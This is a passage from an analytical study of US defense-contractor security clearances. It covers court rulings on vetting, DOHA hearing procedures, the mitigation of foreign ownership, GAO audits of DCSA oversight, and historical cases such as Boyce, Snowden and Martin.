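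At Greene's hearings, the boards relied on statements from people he could not question and often could not identify, and they withheld much of the evidence from him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Defense Department could not take away his job in this way without explicit authorization from the President or Congress, and it found none. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a procedure if one of them authorized it.

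President Eisenhower could therefore have issued an order approving secret accusers, but in February 1960 he signed Executive Order 10865, which gave contractor employees a hearing where they could confront and cross-examine witnesses, with some exceptions. Greene also sued for his lost earnings and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Greene v. United States* (1964), eleven years after his dismissal.

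The protection did not extend to everyone who worked for a contractor. Rachel Brawner cooked at a privately run cafeteria inside the Naval Gun Factory in Washington until the Navy withdrew her entry badge on security grounds, without telling her why. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Navy's action by five votes to four. It distinguished her case from Greene's because he had lost access to his whole profession, while she could cook somewhere else.

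### What the courts did after Greene

The next major case concerned workers who might never see a secret. A 1950 law made it a crime for members of certain Communist organizations to hold any job in a plant that the Secretary of Defense had designated as a defense facility. Eugene Robel, a machinist and a member of the Communist Party, worked at a Seattle shipyard that was designated in 1962. He kept his job, and prosecutors charged him the next year. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court rejected the charge because the law violated freedom of association. The law covered passive members as well as active ones, and harmless jobs as well as sensitive ones. Congress could still pass a narrower law to protect sensitive positions, but it could no longer bar people from an entire defense plant because of their party membership.

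The Court was much less willing to intervene in decisions about clearances themselves. Thomas Egan worked for the government, not a contractor, as a laborer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of a past drinking problem and criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. It reasoned that the agency responsible for a secret should judge whether someone will betray it.

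Jones points out in *DOHA Hearings* that *Egan*, read strictly, limits only one board on one question, but lower courts have applied it more widely. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), a federal appeals court relied on it when refusing to review the merits of a decision to revoke a contractor employee's clearance. An employee who thinks an adjudicator misjudged the evidence therefore has little hope in court, though courts may still hear some constitutional claims.

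High Tech Gays, an organization of gay workers in Silicon Valley, challenged the Defense Department's vetting of gay applicants as unconstitutional. The department put them through expanded investigations and an extra stage of adjudication, which other applicants faced only if something specific in their record raised concern. Its main argument was that foreign intelligence services targeted gay people for blackmail. A district court struck the practice down in 1987, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (1990). The appeals court required only a rational basis for the policy and accepted the department's evidence that Soviet intelligence looked for gay targets.

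The blackmail argument was weak for applicants who were open about being gay, as members of such an organization tended to be, because they had no secret to expose. For those who hid it, the clearance system itself added to the risk of blackmail, because exposure could cost them their careers. The practice ended through political action in August 1995, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12968. The order prohibited discrimination by sexual orientation in access to classified information and barred officials from drawing security conclusions from orientation alone.

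*NASA v. Nelson* (2011) concerned the vetting of contractor employees without clearances. Robert Nelson and 27 colleagues worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. The government classed their jobs as low-risk, and many of them had worked there for years without a government background check. Under an identification policy adopted after the September 11 attacks, they now had to answer questions about recent drug use and treatment, and the government asked their references for any adverse information about them. Those who refused would lose their jobs. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, and unanimously upheld the checks. It found the questions reasonable for an employer and noted that the Privacy Act limits what the government may do with the answers.

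Nelson and his colleagues had not asked for access to secrets, so their case is evidence that vetting also affects people who did not accept it in exchange for classified work. The case is weaker evidence that secrecy itself spreads, because the policy concerned access to federal buildings and computer systems.

### The hearing today

If DCSA cannot find that a clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest, the contractor employee is entitled to a *statement of reasons*, a list of the facts that count against him or her. Lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), part of the Defense Department but separate from DCSA, review the statement before the employee receives it. The *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. The employee has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under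 oath, and any request for a hearing must be in the same answer. If neither side requests a hearing, a judge decides the case from the documents.

At the hearing, a department lawyer presents the government's case, and the employee can bring a lawyer at his or her own expense, or a friend or union representative. Both sides can cross-examine witnesses. The government must support any disputed allegation with substantial evidence, which Jones notes is a lower standard than the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases. The employee must then persuade the judge that he or she can have a clearance anyway. In close cases, according to *Egan*, which DOHA's *Overview* quotes, decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". The judge cannot compel anyone to testify, so the employee must do without the testimony of a supervisor who would speak well of him or her but prefers not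 to appear.

The judge may still consider classified records that the employee cannot see and statements from confidential informants whom the employee cannot question. The employee gets as full a summary as security permits, and only the Secretary of Defense or another agency head can make the final decision against him or her, after personally reviewing the record. Greene would have had a much better chance under these rules, but an employee can still lose a clearance because of secret evidence.

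Either the employee or the government can appeal a loss to a panel of three judges at DOHA, which looks for errors and accepts no new evidence. An employee who loses must wait a year before trying again, and needs an employer willing to request the clearance. Jones describes a software engineer who received her statement of reasons in May 2025, testified by video and lost in January 2026, after 266 days. Of those days, 43 were due to a government shutdown that furloughed all the judges.

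Three gaps limit the right to a hearing:

- The case normally ends if the employee no longer needs access before the hearing begins. An employer that reassigns or dismisses a worker on hearing of the allegations can therefore prevent a ruling on them, although a worker whose clearance the government has suspended can ask in writing to continue.
- The Secretary can deny or revoke a clearance without the hearing procedure, if he or she personally determines that national security rules it out. Nobody can review that determination.
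- The procedure does not cover access to *sensitive compartmented information*, which comes from intelligence sources, or to special access programs, which protect especially sensitive projects. The agency in charge decides those cases.

The last gap matters for the argument about the nuclear state because the employees with the weakest right to a hearing handle many of the most dangerous secrets that contractors hold.

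### How often applicants win

Most applicants never need a hearing. DOHA's director told NISPPAC in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. DOHA had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons over the past calendar year and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate. The people named in those 90 statements avoided a hearing on faulty allegations.

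Applicants who go before a judge do worse. DOHA publishes each decision with names removed, but not totals of wins and losses. ClearanceJobs counted 627 published cases in its latest yearly review, a quarter fewer than the year before. Financial problems were more common than all other issues combined, and judges upheld most of the denials based on them. Even an exact success rate would not show whether the hearings are fair, because the strongest applicants may have won earlier and some of the weakest never respond.

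### Changes in 2025 and 2026

DOHA's judges are Defense Department lawyers who lack the job protection of federal court judges. The Secretary of Defense has now formally appointed all of them, to comply with recent Supreme Court rulings on how such officials must be appointed. This strengthens the legal basis for their authority but also ties them more visibly to a political appointee. By May 2025, over 85 percent of hearings took place by video. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also planned a full review of the 13 guidelines, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025).

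Presidential orders have further strained the system. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 public letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. Some former intelligence officials sit on contractors' boards, and industry members of NISPPAC complained in March 2026 that they had still received no guidance on how such orders affected their companies. In April 2025, Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, pending a review. The company employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order applied to employees because of where they worked, which is hard to reconcile with a system that is supposed to judge each person individually.

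### Who corrected the system

On a favorable reading, this is the history of a democracy correcting its security system. Greene lost his career on the word of accusers he never saw, and within eight months of his victory every contractor employee covered by the program had a right to confront witnesses. Robel kept a ban on Communists from covering whole factories. The Defense Department is only now trying to give soldiers and its own civilian staff the protections that contractor employees have had since 1960. The reasons for denial have also shifted, from personal associations such as a former wife's friends in the 1950s to mostly unpaid debts today.

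The record also supports a less favorable reading. Of the five main cases, individuals won the two from 1959 and 1967 and lost the three since. The courts did not end discrimination against gay applicants, which had lasted about four decades by the time Clinton prohibited it. The prohibition did not help people who had given up on defense work in those years or never applied. The main protections rest on executive orders, which a later president can change without Congress's approval.

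Both readings are accurate, but the second better shows how far the system can be trusted to correct itself. Courts have been most useful when officials lacked legal authority or punished people whose work had little to do with secrets. Vetting consists of judging individual character, and courts have done little about bad judgments of that kind. The system therefore only partly passes the test of independent review. An employee gets a real hearing before someone other than the original adjudicator, but that person works for the department whose secrets are at stake.

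This record does not confirm the nuclear-state thesis either. Excluding gay applicants was unjust, but it drew on a prejudice common throughout American society, and many states still criminalized gay sex when the appeals court ruled in 1990. Security officials gave that prejudice a respectable reason and helped it last. The people they excluded could still organize, sue in open court and campaign for the order that ended the practice, which they could not have done in the kind of society Hayes predicted.

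## How foreign-owned companies are allowed to do classified work

A foreign-owned company can be a security risk even if all its engineers hold clearances, because its owner can replace their managers, choose their contracts and ask to see their work. The United States lets foreigners own and profit from companies that do classified work, but takes away some or nearly all of the control that normally comes with ownership.

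### What counts as foreign influence

A foreign interest can have power over a company without owning any of it. A lender can threaten to call in a loan, and a customer who provides a third of the revenue can make demands. The SF 328 disclosure form therefore covers much more than shares. Jones, in *FOCI and the SF-328*, describes the nine questions of the February 2026 version. A company has to answer yes in cases such as these:

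- Foreigners own 5 percent or more of any class of its stock. Holdings from the same country count together, so no single investor has to reach 5 percent.
- The company itself owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business.
- A foreign person can influence who sits on its board, even if that person has never used the power. A forgotten veto in a shareholder agreement is enough.
- It owes money to a foreign person or has a contract with one, including a contract for payroll or software development abroad.
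- It gets 5 percent of its revenue from one foreign person, or 15 percent from all foreign sources together.

The form also asks about foreign officers. The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes to complete on average, but Jones points out that this average includes companies with nothing to disclose. A company with real foreign ownership has to attach its shareholder agreements, organization charts and governance documents.

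If a company answers yes, DCSA weighs eight factors listed in the NISPOM rule rather than disqualifying it outright. Three concern foreign governments: their record of espionage against American targets, their security agreements with the United States, and their ownership or control of the company. Four others are the company's record of unauthorized technology transfers, its compliance with US law, the sensitivity of the information it would receive, and the source and size of the foreign stake, traced up through every parent company. The eighth is any other evidence that a foreign interest could control or influence the company. No ownership percentage decides the outcome by itself, so DCSA can treat a 6 percent stake held by a hostile state more severely than a 60 percent stake held by a Canadian pension fund.

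If the foreign influence comes from debt or customers, the company can renegotiate a loan, find other buyers, or show that it would survive without the foreign money. It can also separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of the business. Foreign ownership is harder to deal with because the government wants the owner to keep the investment.

A foreign takeover may also need to pass a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury. This review runs in parallel with DCSA's but on a different timetable, and DCSA must still make its own decision even if the committee approves the takeover.

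### Four levels of separation

The mildest instrument is a *board resolution*, used when the foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a board seat. DCSA's guidance page *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national with 10 percent of the voting stock. The board identifies the shareholder and the shares, and certifies that the shareholder is excluded from classified information, much as it does for an uncleared director. It renews the certification every year, and its membership does not change. The shareholder keeps the ordinary rights of a minority investor, and the company can receive any classified information its clearance allows.

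A *security control agreement* applies when the foreign holder does not control the company but is entitled to a seat on its board. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent of the company. The holder's representative, called an inside director, votes on business matters like any other director but gets no classified information. To balance the inside director, the board must also include at least one *outside director*, a cleared US citizen with no previous ties to the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. The agreement does not bar the company from any category of classified information.

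A *special security agreement* lets a foreign interest own most or all of a company, or otherwise control it, and still take part in running it. The outside directors must outnumber the inside directors, according to *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023), a set of slides by the official in charge of vetting companies. DCSA's model board has three outside directors, one or two cleared company officers, and one or two inside directors without clearances. The owner keeps its rights as an owner and can argue for a new product line or a lower budget, but it cannot have a majority on the board. The outside directors monitor how it uses its rights. The company loses automatic access to *proscribed information*, which consists of Top Secret material, intelligence from sensitive sources, special access programs, communications security and Restricted Data.

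In a *proxy agreement*, the owner gives up nearly all control by transferring its voting rights to three cleared, government-approved US citizens with no ties to either company. These proxy holders sit on the board and elect its other members, none of whom represents the owner. They still need the owner's consent for a few decisions that could destroy its investment: selling the company or a large part of its assets, pledging its stock as security, merging it, dissolving it, or filing for bankruptcy. The proxy holders and the owner may consult each other within the terms of the agreement, but the proxy holders decide everything else. A *voting trust* works almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares. Under either arrangement, the company must be able to survive as a business without its owner.

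In return, a company under a proxy agreement or voting trust can receive proscribed information and compete for any classified contract. Jones observes that the more an arrangement restricts the owner, the less it restricts the company's classified work. A foreign buyer therefore has to choose between having a say in the business and the company having unrestricted access to the most secret contracts.

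In exceptional cases, DCSA can grant a limited clearance to a company that cannot or will not accept any of these instruments. This clearance covers a single, narrowly defined contract, and the contracting agency must say that the company's access is essential. The United States must normally have a security agreement with the owner's government.

### Keeping the owner out of the files

Controlling who sits on the board does not stop an engineer from emailing a drawing to a colleague at the parent company. All the arrangements except the board resolution therefore require a *government security committee*, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and the directors who are cleared officers of the company. Inside directors cannot join. The committee ensures that the company investigates and reports violations. Its chair must agree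 before management appoints or replaces the facility security officer, so the parent company cannot simply have an officer removed for being too strict.

The company must also write a *technology control plan*, which sets out how it will keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they are not authorized to see, usually through distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. An *electronic communications plan* specifies which networks the company shares with its parent and which it keeps separate. Kitzman adds that this plan allows monitoring of all communications between the company and its affiliates. Other plans cover services that the two companies provide to each other and the location of their offices, since a cleared company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent.

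The communications plan can subject a foreign-owned company's whole workforce to security measures that would otherwise apply only to employees with clearances. An uncleared accountant who emails the parent company every week, for example, may have to accept monitoring of those messages. The added loss of privacy is small, because most employers can read work email anyway.

Each year, the committee's chair reports to DCSA on how the company has carried out the agreement, including any violations and their remedies. DCSA also meets the committee at least once a year to discuss what is working and what needs to change. Special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts expire after five years, so the company and DCSA have to renew them.

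### The national interest determination

A company under a special security agreement can still get proscribed information if DCSA makes a *national interest determination*, a finding that access is consistent with US national security. DCSA can make this finding alone for Top Secret material and special access programs. For the other three categories, a second agency must agree: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for sensitive intelligence, the Department of Energy for Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency for communications security. A parallel regulation for government agencies, the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, gives the second agency 30 days to answer, though the agency can extend the process by asking for more information. If the agency refuses, the company cannot get information in that category.

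Jones puts the minimum delay at 60 days when two agencies are involved, and cleared employees may be on the payroll with nothing to do during that time. But the company does not need new consent for each later task or renewal, as long as the type of information and the terms of access stay the same.

Under a 2018 law, a subsidiary with a special security agreement needs no national interest determination if its ultimate parent and every company in between are in the national technology and industrial base, a group of closely allied countries whose defense industries US law treats as partly integrated. Jones lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. An American subsidiary that a British parent holds through a company in Luxembourg would not qualify. The exemption removes an extra approval, but the subsidiary still needs the outside directors, the committee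 and the separate networks.

### Larkfield with a Danish shareholder

Suppose the Danish turbine maker, already a customer of Larkfield Sensors, starts buying Larkfield's shares. Larkfield's board consists of the chief executive and the operations manager, who both have security clearances, and two American directors who do not.

| Danish stake | Instrument | A board that meets the rules | Government security committee |
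| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 percent, no seat | Board resolution | The existing four directors | Not required |
| 30 percent, one seat | Security control agreement | The existing four, one Danish inside director and one outside director | The outside director, the chief executive and the operations manager |
| 70 percent, two seats | Special security agreement | Three outside directors, the chief executive, the operations manager and two Danish inside directors | The three outside directors, the chief executive and the operations manager |
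| 70 percent, no seats | Proxy agreement | Three proxy holders, the chief executive and the operations manager | All five directors |

The Danish company holds 80,000 of Larkfield's one million shares, or 8 percent. This is above the 5 percent threshold on the SF 328, so Larkfield updates the form, and its board certifies that the shareholder will have no access to the Navy's pump data. That may not be enough if the shares come with special rights. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, a minority investor who can veto board decisions may need a stricter arrangement.

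The Danish company owns 30 percent of Larkfield, so its director can vote on the price of turbine sensors but has to leave the room when the board discusses the submarine pumps. Larkfield must now find an outside director who has no connection to either company and can get a Secret clearance. It also needs a technology control plan and a security committee, even though the contract involves only eight of its 60 employees.

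The Danish company owns 70 percent of the shares but holds only two of seven board seats. Larkfield can continue the pump project without a national interest determination, because noise levels classified Secret are not proscribed information. If the Navy later wants the engineers to see Top Secret data on submarine patrols, DCSA will have to make one, since Denmark is not on the list of exempt allies.

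A proxy agreement would avoid that step, but the Danish company would then have no say in the turbine business, which was its reason for buying Larkfield. It could move the pump project into a subsidiary and put only that subsidiary under a proxy agreement. But the subsidiary would have to be viable on its own, and a business with eight people and one Navy contract probably would not be. The strictest form of separation therefore suits large companies better than small ones.

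Foreign-owned companies can do a great deal of work under these rules. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems, makes the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle and the F-35 fighter's electronic warfare system, and it operates under a special security agreement. The British parent owns the whole business, but its representatives cannot form a majority on the subsidiary's board, and it has no right to see the classified designs of weapons from which it profits. The European-owned uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico is another example. The US government evidently thinks it can keep a foreign owner away from the secrets of a major weapons supplier, but that does not establish how well it checks.

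### What GAO found in 2005

For a July 2005 report on the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, GAO staff visited nine field offices and examined 27 case files on contractors with foreign ties. They did not choose the files at random, so the results do not show how common the problems were.

The agency depended on contractors to report their own foreign ties, and some reported them very late. One waited 21 months before disclosing a subcontract with a foreign company. Another hired a foreign national as its corporate president, and the agency learned of it nine months later, when an inspector happened to look at the contractor's website. A third had a foreign national on its board for 15 months, and the agency did not know until GAO's auditors found out. Two contractors kept working without any protective arrangement after foreign companies bought them, one for two months and the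 other for at least six. The rules at the time required the agency to suspend their clearances, but officials at both contractors said it had not.

The agency also did not know how many companies were under foreign influence. It kept central records for voting trusts, proxy agreements and special security agreements, but the files on other arrangements were on paper in field offices. Inspectors had to judge loan agreements and chains of holding companies, but the agency did not require them to have financial or legal training. Some inspectors told GAO that they did not hold the required annual meetings.

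The Defense Department rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the other. It argued that knowing the dates of foreign transactions would not help protect classified information, and that fewer than 3 percent of about 12,000 cleared companies had any such arrangement. GAO replied that the department could not know this percentage because nobody had collected the data, and concluded that the agency was running the process on "blind faith".

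GAO was right about the missing data. Its examples, such as late reports, showed weak oversight rather than leaks or foreign owners reading secret files. But they also showed that the agency had no good way of noticing if a foreign owner did read them.

### What changed afterwards

GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) reports that the agency had improved how it identifies contractors under possible foreign influence. Kitzman's 2023 slides describe DCSA checking news reports and automated data feeds as well as contractors' own submissions. Such checks could have revealed the foreign president whom the inspector found by chance. GAO had also found that some arrangements in 2005 did not provide for monitoring email, a weakness the communications plan addresses.

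In 2005, some field offices rarely suspended a clearance if the contractor was negotiating in good faith, although the manual required suspension. The NISPOM rule now allows the clearance to continue during such negotiations, as long as nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. The change is reasonable when the buyer is a Canadian company and a suspension would disrupt a weapons program, but it also permits some of the unprotected periods that GAO had criticized.

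Inspections remain a problem. According to GAO's 2026 report, DCSA's 2024 guidance named as one of the agency's main risks the facilities under foreign influence that had gone more than 18 months without a review (the baseline is 12 months). Officials in the Mid-Atlantic region, one of four, said their region had about 45 percent of all such facilities. Jones found no federal source that gives the national total. DCSA is spending about $163 million on a new data system, starting with a module for checking companies for foreign influence before they enter the program.

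### Extending the rules to unclassified contracts

So far, the government has examined foreign ownership mainly at companies that want a facility clearance. DCSA found about 1,200 companies eligible each year in that process, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* (2025). A company that does only unclassified work for the Defense Department has not faced the same review, even if it handles sensitive technical data.

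In 2019 Congress told the department to close this gap. On May 7, 2026, the department published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. It would apply to contractors and subcontractors at any level with a contract worth more than $5 million. They would have to submit the SF 328 and identify their foreign owners before an award. If officials found a risk that could be contained, the company would have to accept their measures and carry them out within 90 days of the award. The company would also have three business days to report any later change that might bring it under foreign influence. Anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States would count as a foreign interest, so a company would also have to disclose a founder with a green card.

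The department estimates that 37,740 entities could be affected, three times the number of cleared facilities that DCSA oversees. Officials reached this rough estimate by multiplying the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year by an assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per bidder. They estimated that confirming the disclosures are current would cost $168,534 a year, but they left out the cost of the protective measures, which is likely to be the larger expense for a company that has to appoint outside directors or separate its networks.

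Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official decided that a contract put sensitive data, systems or processes at risk. The department has not yet named the official. The official's decisions could extend the rules to many technology companies that have never sought a clearance, including AI labs with foreign investors.

CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, accepts that the department should know who owns its suppliers, but objects that the proposal would move a system built for security into ordinary purchasing without clear enough procedures. Covington, a law firm that advises contractors, notes that the existing system protects classified information, which officials have marked, while the proposal would protect "sensitive" data and guard against a "potential risk to national security" without defining either term. The proposal also does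 not list the measures a company might have to accept or specify whether DCSA or the purchasing office would make the final decision.

This vagueness bears on limited scope, the first test of bounded secrecy. A company can't look up whether an official will consider its data sensitive, the way it can look up whether a document is Secret. The proposal is also evidence for the pressure that Winner described, since it applies controls designed for secrets to work that is not secret. It is a mild case, because the rules would bind only companies that choose to sell to the Defense Department, and they would restrict ownership and management rather than what anyone may say or publish. Congress required the rules in a public law, and outsiders could comment before they took effect.

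The department received 36 comments before the July 6, 2026, deadline. The rule was still a proposal on July 21, according to Butzel's *Analyzing DoD's Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026). Covington expected the final version before the end of the year.

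## How well contractors have kept secrets

Clearances, vetting and limits on foreign owners exist to keep classified information away from people who would misuse it. The fifth test of bounded secrecy is whether they succeed, and nobody has measured this directly. Auditors have examined how well the government supervises contractors, DCSA counts inspections and violations, and some thefts have become public, but there is no count of the secrets contractors have lost.

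### What happened after 93 reported violations

In 2004, GAO examined what the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, did when a contractor reported a violation. GAO chose 13 facilities of different sizes, clearance levels and locations that had reported violations since January 2001, and read the Service's files on all 93 violations at those facilities.

For each violation, the agency had to decide whether the contractor had lost the information, compromised it, probably compromised it, or kept it safe. Unless the information was safe, the agency had to tell the government customer, so the customer could assess the damage and try to limit it. In 39 of the 93 cases, the agency reached no decision. Eight of these came from one facility where employees repeatedly failed to secure a room for classified material. In another 30, inspectors recorded conclusions that the agency's manual did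 not allow, such as "compromise cannot be determined", and they told the customer in only five. In the other 24 cases, the agency reached a conclusion the manual allowed, and in 14 of those it found a loss or an actual or suspected compromise.

Warnings that did reach a customer often came late. Of 16 notifications, 11 took more than 30 days. In one case, a subcontractor spent five months trying to learn from its prime contractor whose information it might have exposed.

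The Defense Department objected that GAO had not tested how well contractors protect classified information, and said that 99 percent of security reviews had found their protection satisfactory. GAO replied that the supervising agency's own officials had said they did not track ratings, and that an inspector could rate a facility satisfactory despite a failing that could lead to a compromise. The 99 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that contractors were protecting secrets well. But the department was right that GAO had audited the agency supervising contractors, and GAO itself wrote that weak supervision does not necessarily mean contractors are failing. GAO's sample can't show how well contractors perform overall either, because it was not random and included only facilities that had reported something.

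The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations in its written reply, but later said it would not carry out seven of them. When GAO checked again in 2017, it counted those seven as implemented, though the evidence for one is weak. GAO had asked the agency to consider deadlines for telling customers about compromised information. GAO closed that recommendation because a 2015 manual set deadlines for telling customers about facility clearance decisions, not about compromised information. The agency never carried out the eighth recommendation, which was to check whether its inspectors understood the criteria for judging a compromise.

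### Inspections that did not take place

By 2018, the inspecting agency stored its records in databases instead of the paper folders that had prevented it from spotting trends in 2004. For its 2018 review, GAO again chose 13 facilities, this time all with foreign owners or investors, and the results again do not generalize to other facilities. The inspecting agency's main problem was now capacity. It had been unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016, and an average field office had about eight inspectors for 470 facilities.

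The agency planned to replace its standard checklist with a security plan for each facility, based on what the facility held and who might want it. GAO recommended that the agency first decide who would do what, and with what resources. The agency agreed, and GAO closed the recommendation after the agency adopted a communication strategy and set up a center to oversee lower-risk facilities remotely.

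That center is now one of DCSA's weak points. For its 2026 report, GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 DCSA field staff, and all 12 groups criticized the center. In June 2025, the center had 11 government employees and 47 contractors to oversee about 5,000 facilities.

The pandemic nearly stopped reviews, with only 49 in fiscal year 2021. DCSA completed 3,618 of the 9,611 required in 2023, then 4,692 in 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. Its predecessor completed about 9,000 in 2002 with fewer inspectors. The comparison is rough because reviews now also cover things such as insider threat programs, which contractors did not need in 2002.

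DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. Companies' own checks do not reliably replace these reviews. Field staff in six of the groups said that many insider threat programs were ineffective. When one inspector asked a five-person company about its program, the company answered that its employees look at each other. Staff in six groups also described self-inspections that companies had filled in without really looking.

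In 2023, DCSA asked for money to close the gap, and its preferred option would have added 436 field positions. By September 2025, Pentagon officials had not funded any of the options, and they told GAO that the request lacked supporting data. They were considering longer intervals between reviews, which would shrink the backlog without adding visits. GAO accepts this as a legitimate choice if the department deliberately decides to take more risk.

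### What the counts measure

Contractors themselves reported most of the 815 violations that DCSA documented in fiscal year 2025. Most of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, for example when an engineer types a Secret figure into an ordinary email. Because the count depends on self-reporting, a company that monitors its networks well and reports its mistakes will look worse than one that notices nothing. A rise in the count could therefore mean that security is improving. Ratings are no more helpful, since GAO's 2026 report explains the five grades but doesn't give the number of facilities that received each.

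Contractors also report suspicious contacts, such as an odd request for technical data or an approach at a conference. They sent more than 46,000 such reports in fiscal year 2016, almost 18 percent more than the year before, while the staff who analyzed them grew by 7 percent. In 2023, DCSA identified thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to get classified information or technology. Nearly two thirds of the suspicious contact reports concerned East Asia and the Pacific or the Near East. These numbers show that foreign services want what contractors have, but they don't measure how often those services succeed, because people who steal secrets try to avoid contacts that would be reported.

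*An Agency in Transition*, a Defense Security Service information sheet about the agency's reform, said that adversaries were successfully "stealing our national security information and technology". The agency was arguing for change, so it had a reason to stress the threat, and the phrase also covers unclassified technology. Still, the agency ran the contractor security program and did not believe that the program was stopping the thefts.

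*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, compared the NISP with the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records and payment cards, among others. It found too little public data on security performance to say which approach works best, so it does not show whether the NISP does better or worse than the others. It did find that security gaps are more frequent in systems whose overseers lack staff, expertise or legal power. Health privacy regulators, for example, lost 30 percent of their investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. DCSA's unfinished inspections fit the same pattern, although they show a gap in checking and not necessarily one in security.

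### Four known losses

In 1974 TRW, a California company that built spy satellites for the CIA, hired 21-year-old Christopher Boyce. He soon had a Top Secret clearance and a job in the vault that handled coded messages. From 1975 he took out cipher keys and satellite documents, and his childhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold them to Soviet officers in Mexico City.

Both vetting and physical security failed at TRW. Boyce told a Senate subcommittee in 1985 that investigators had not questioned his friends, who knew about his drug use and political anger. He also said that employees drank alcohol in the vault. TRW had not noticed anything wrong before January 1977, when Mexican police arrested Lee outside the Soviet embassy and the theft came to light.

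Edward Snowden worked at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, first for Dell and from spring 2013 for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Many of the documents he took were Top Secret, and the House Intelligence Committee estimated in 2016 that he had taken 1.5 million in all. It dated his first mass downloads to 2012, when he still worked for Dell. As a system administrator, he could reach files unrelated to his work, and the NSA did not notice him copying them. The NSA was responsible for both safeguards that failed, need-to-know and user monitoring, because the files were on its network. Officials later also faulted his 2011 background check, which another private company had done.

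Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016, including Booz Allen, and for about two decades he took secret papers and files home. In August 2016, FBI agents found them in his house, his shed and his car, along with storage devices that held up to 50 terabytes of data. Some of the material was Top Secret. Nobody had stopped him at the exits, and reinvestigations had not revealed the habit. Prosecutors never showed that he gave anything to anyone. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information and received a nine-year sentence in 2019.

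The fourth case was a hack that involved no insider. In January and February 2018, according to the *Washington Post*, hackers working for the Chinese government took 614 gigabytes from a contractor of the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. The files described Sea Dragon, a secret project for a submarine-launched anti-ship missile, and included data on sensors and on submarines' cryptographic systems. The contractor kept the files on an unclassified network. Officials told the newspaper that the material could count as classified when combined.

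Ordinary network security failed here, and so did the division between classified and unclassified information. The NISPOM rule requires government authorization only for computers that handle classified information. A separate contract clause, which Mitch and colleagues list as its own system, covers other sensitive defense data. A country can therefore follow its classification rules and still lose the substance of a secret weapon if intruders steal enough unclassified files about it.

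These cases also show that DCSA inspections are a poor guide to some of the worst losses. Snowden took his files from a government site, so DCSA could have given Booz Allen's own offices the highest rating while he was copying the files. Boyce's vault served the CIA, and the heads of the intelligence agencies have kept authority over contractors' access to their own programs. GAO's 2004 review left out special access programs. The audits therefore mostly cover the ordinary part of the system, but the most notorious insiders had access to more sensitive parts.

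### Contractors, civil servants and soldiers

The Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, has studied Americans who have spied since 1947. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covers 173 people, and her 2017 update covers 209. Members of the armed forces were the largest group during the Cold War, and contractor employees have been a small minority throughout. Among those in the 2008 edition who began spying after 1990, civilians outnumbered service members two to one. But "civilians" includes federal employees and people with no government work, and 37 percent of all those who began after 1990 had no clearance.

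Contractors made up about a fifth of all cleared people in 2013, so their small share of the spies is roughly what one would expect if they were no worse than anyone else. This is mildly favorable evidence, but the studies cannot support a much stronger conclusion. They count only people whom the authorities caught or publicly identified, and they treat a sailor who sold one manual the same as a spy who gave away a whole intelligence network. They also leave out thefts like the one from the Navy's contractor, in which no American did the spying.

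### Why nobody can compute a leak rate

A leak rate would be the number of thefts divided by the person-years of access, but neither figure is available.

Nobody can count the thefts that went unnoticed. Boyce might have kept stealing for years if Lee had been more careful outside an embassy, and Martin stole for two decades. The known cases are those of thieves who were unlucky, careless or, like Snowden, willing to go public.

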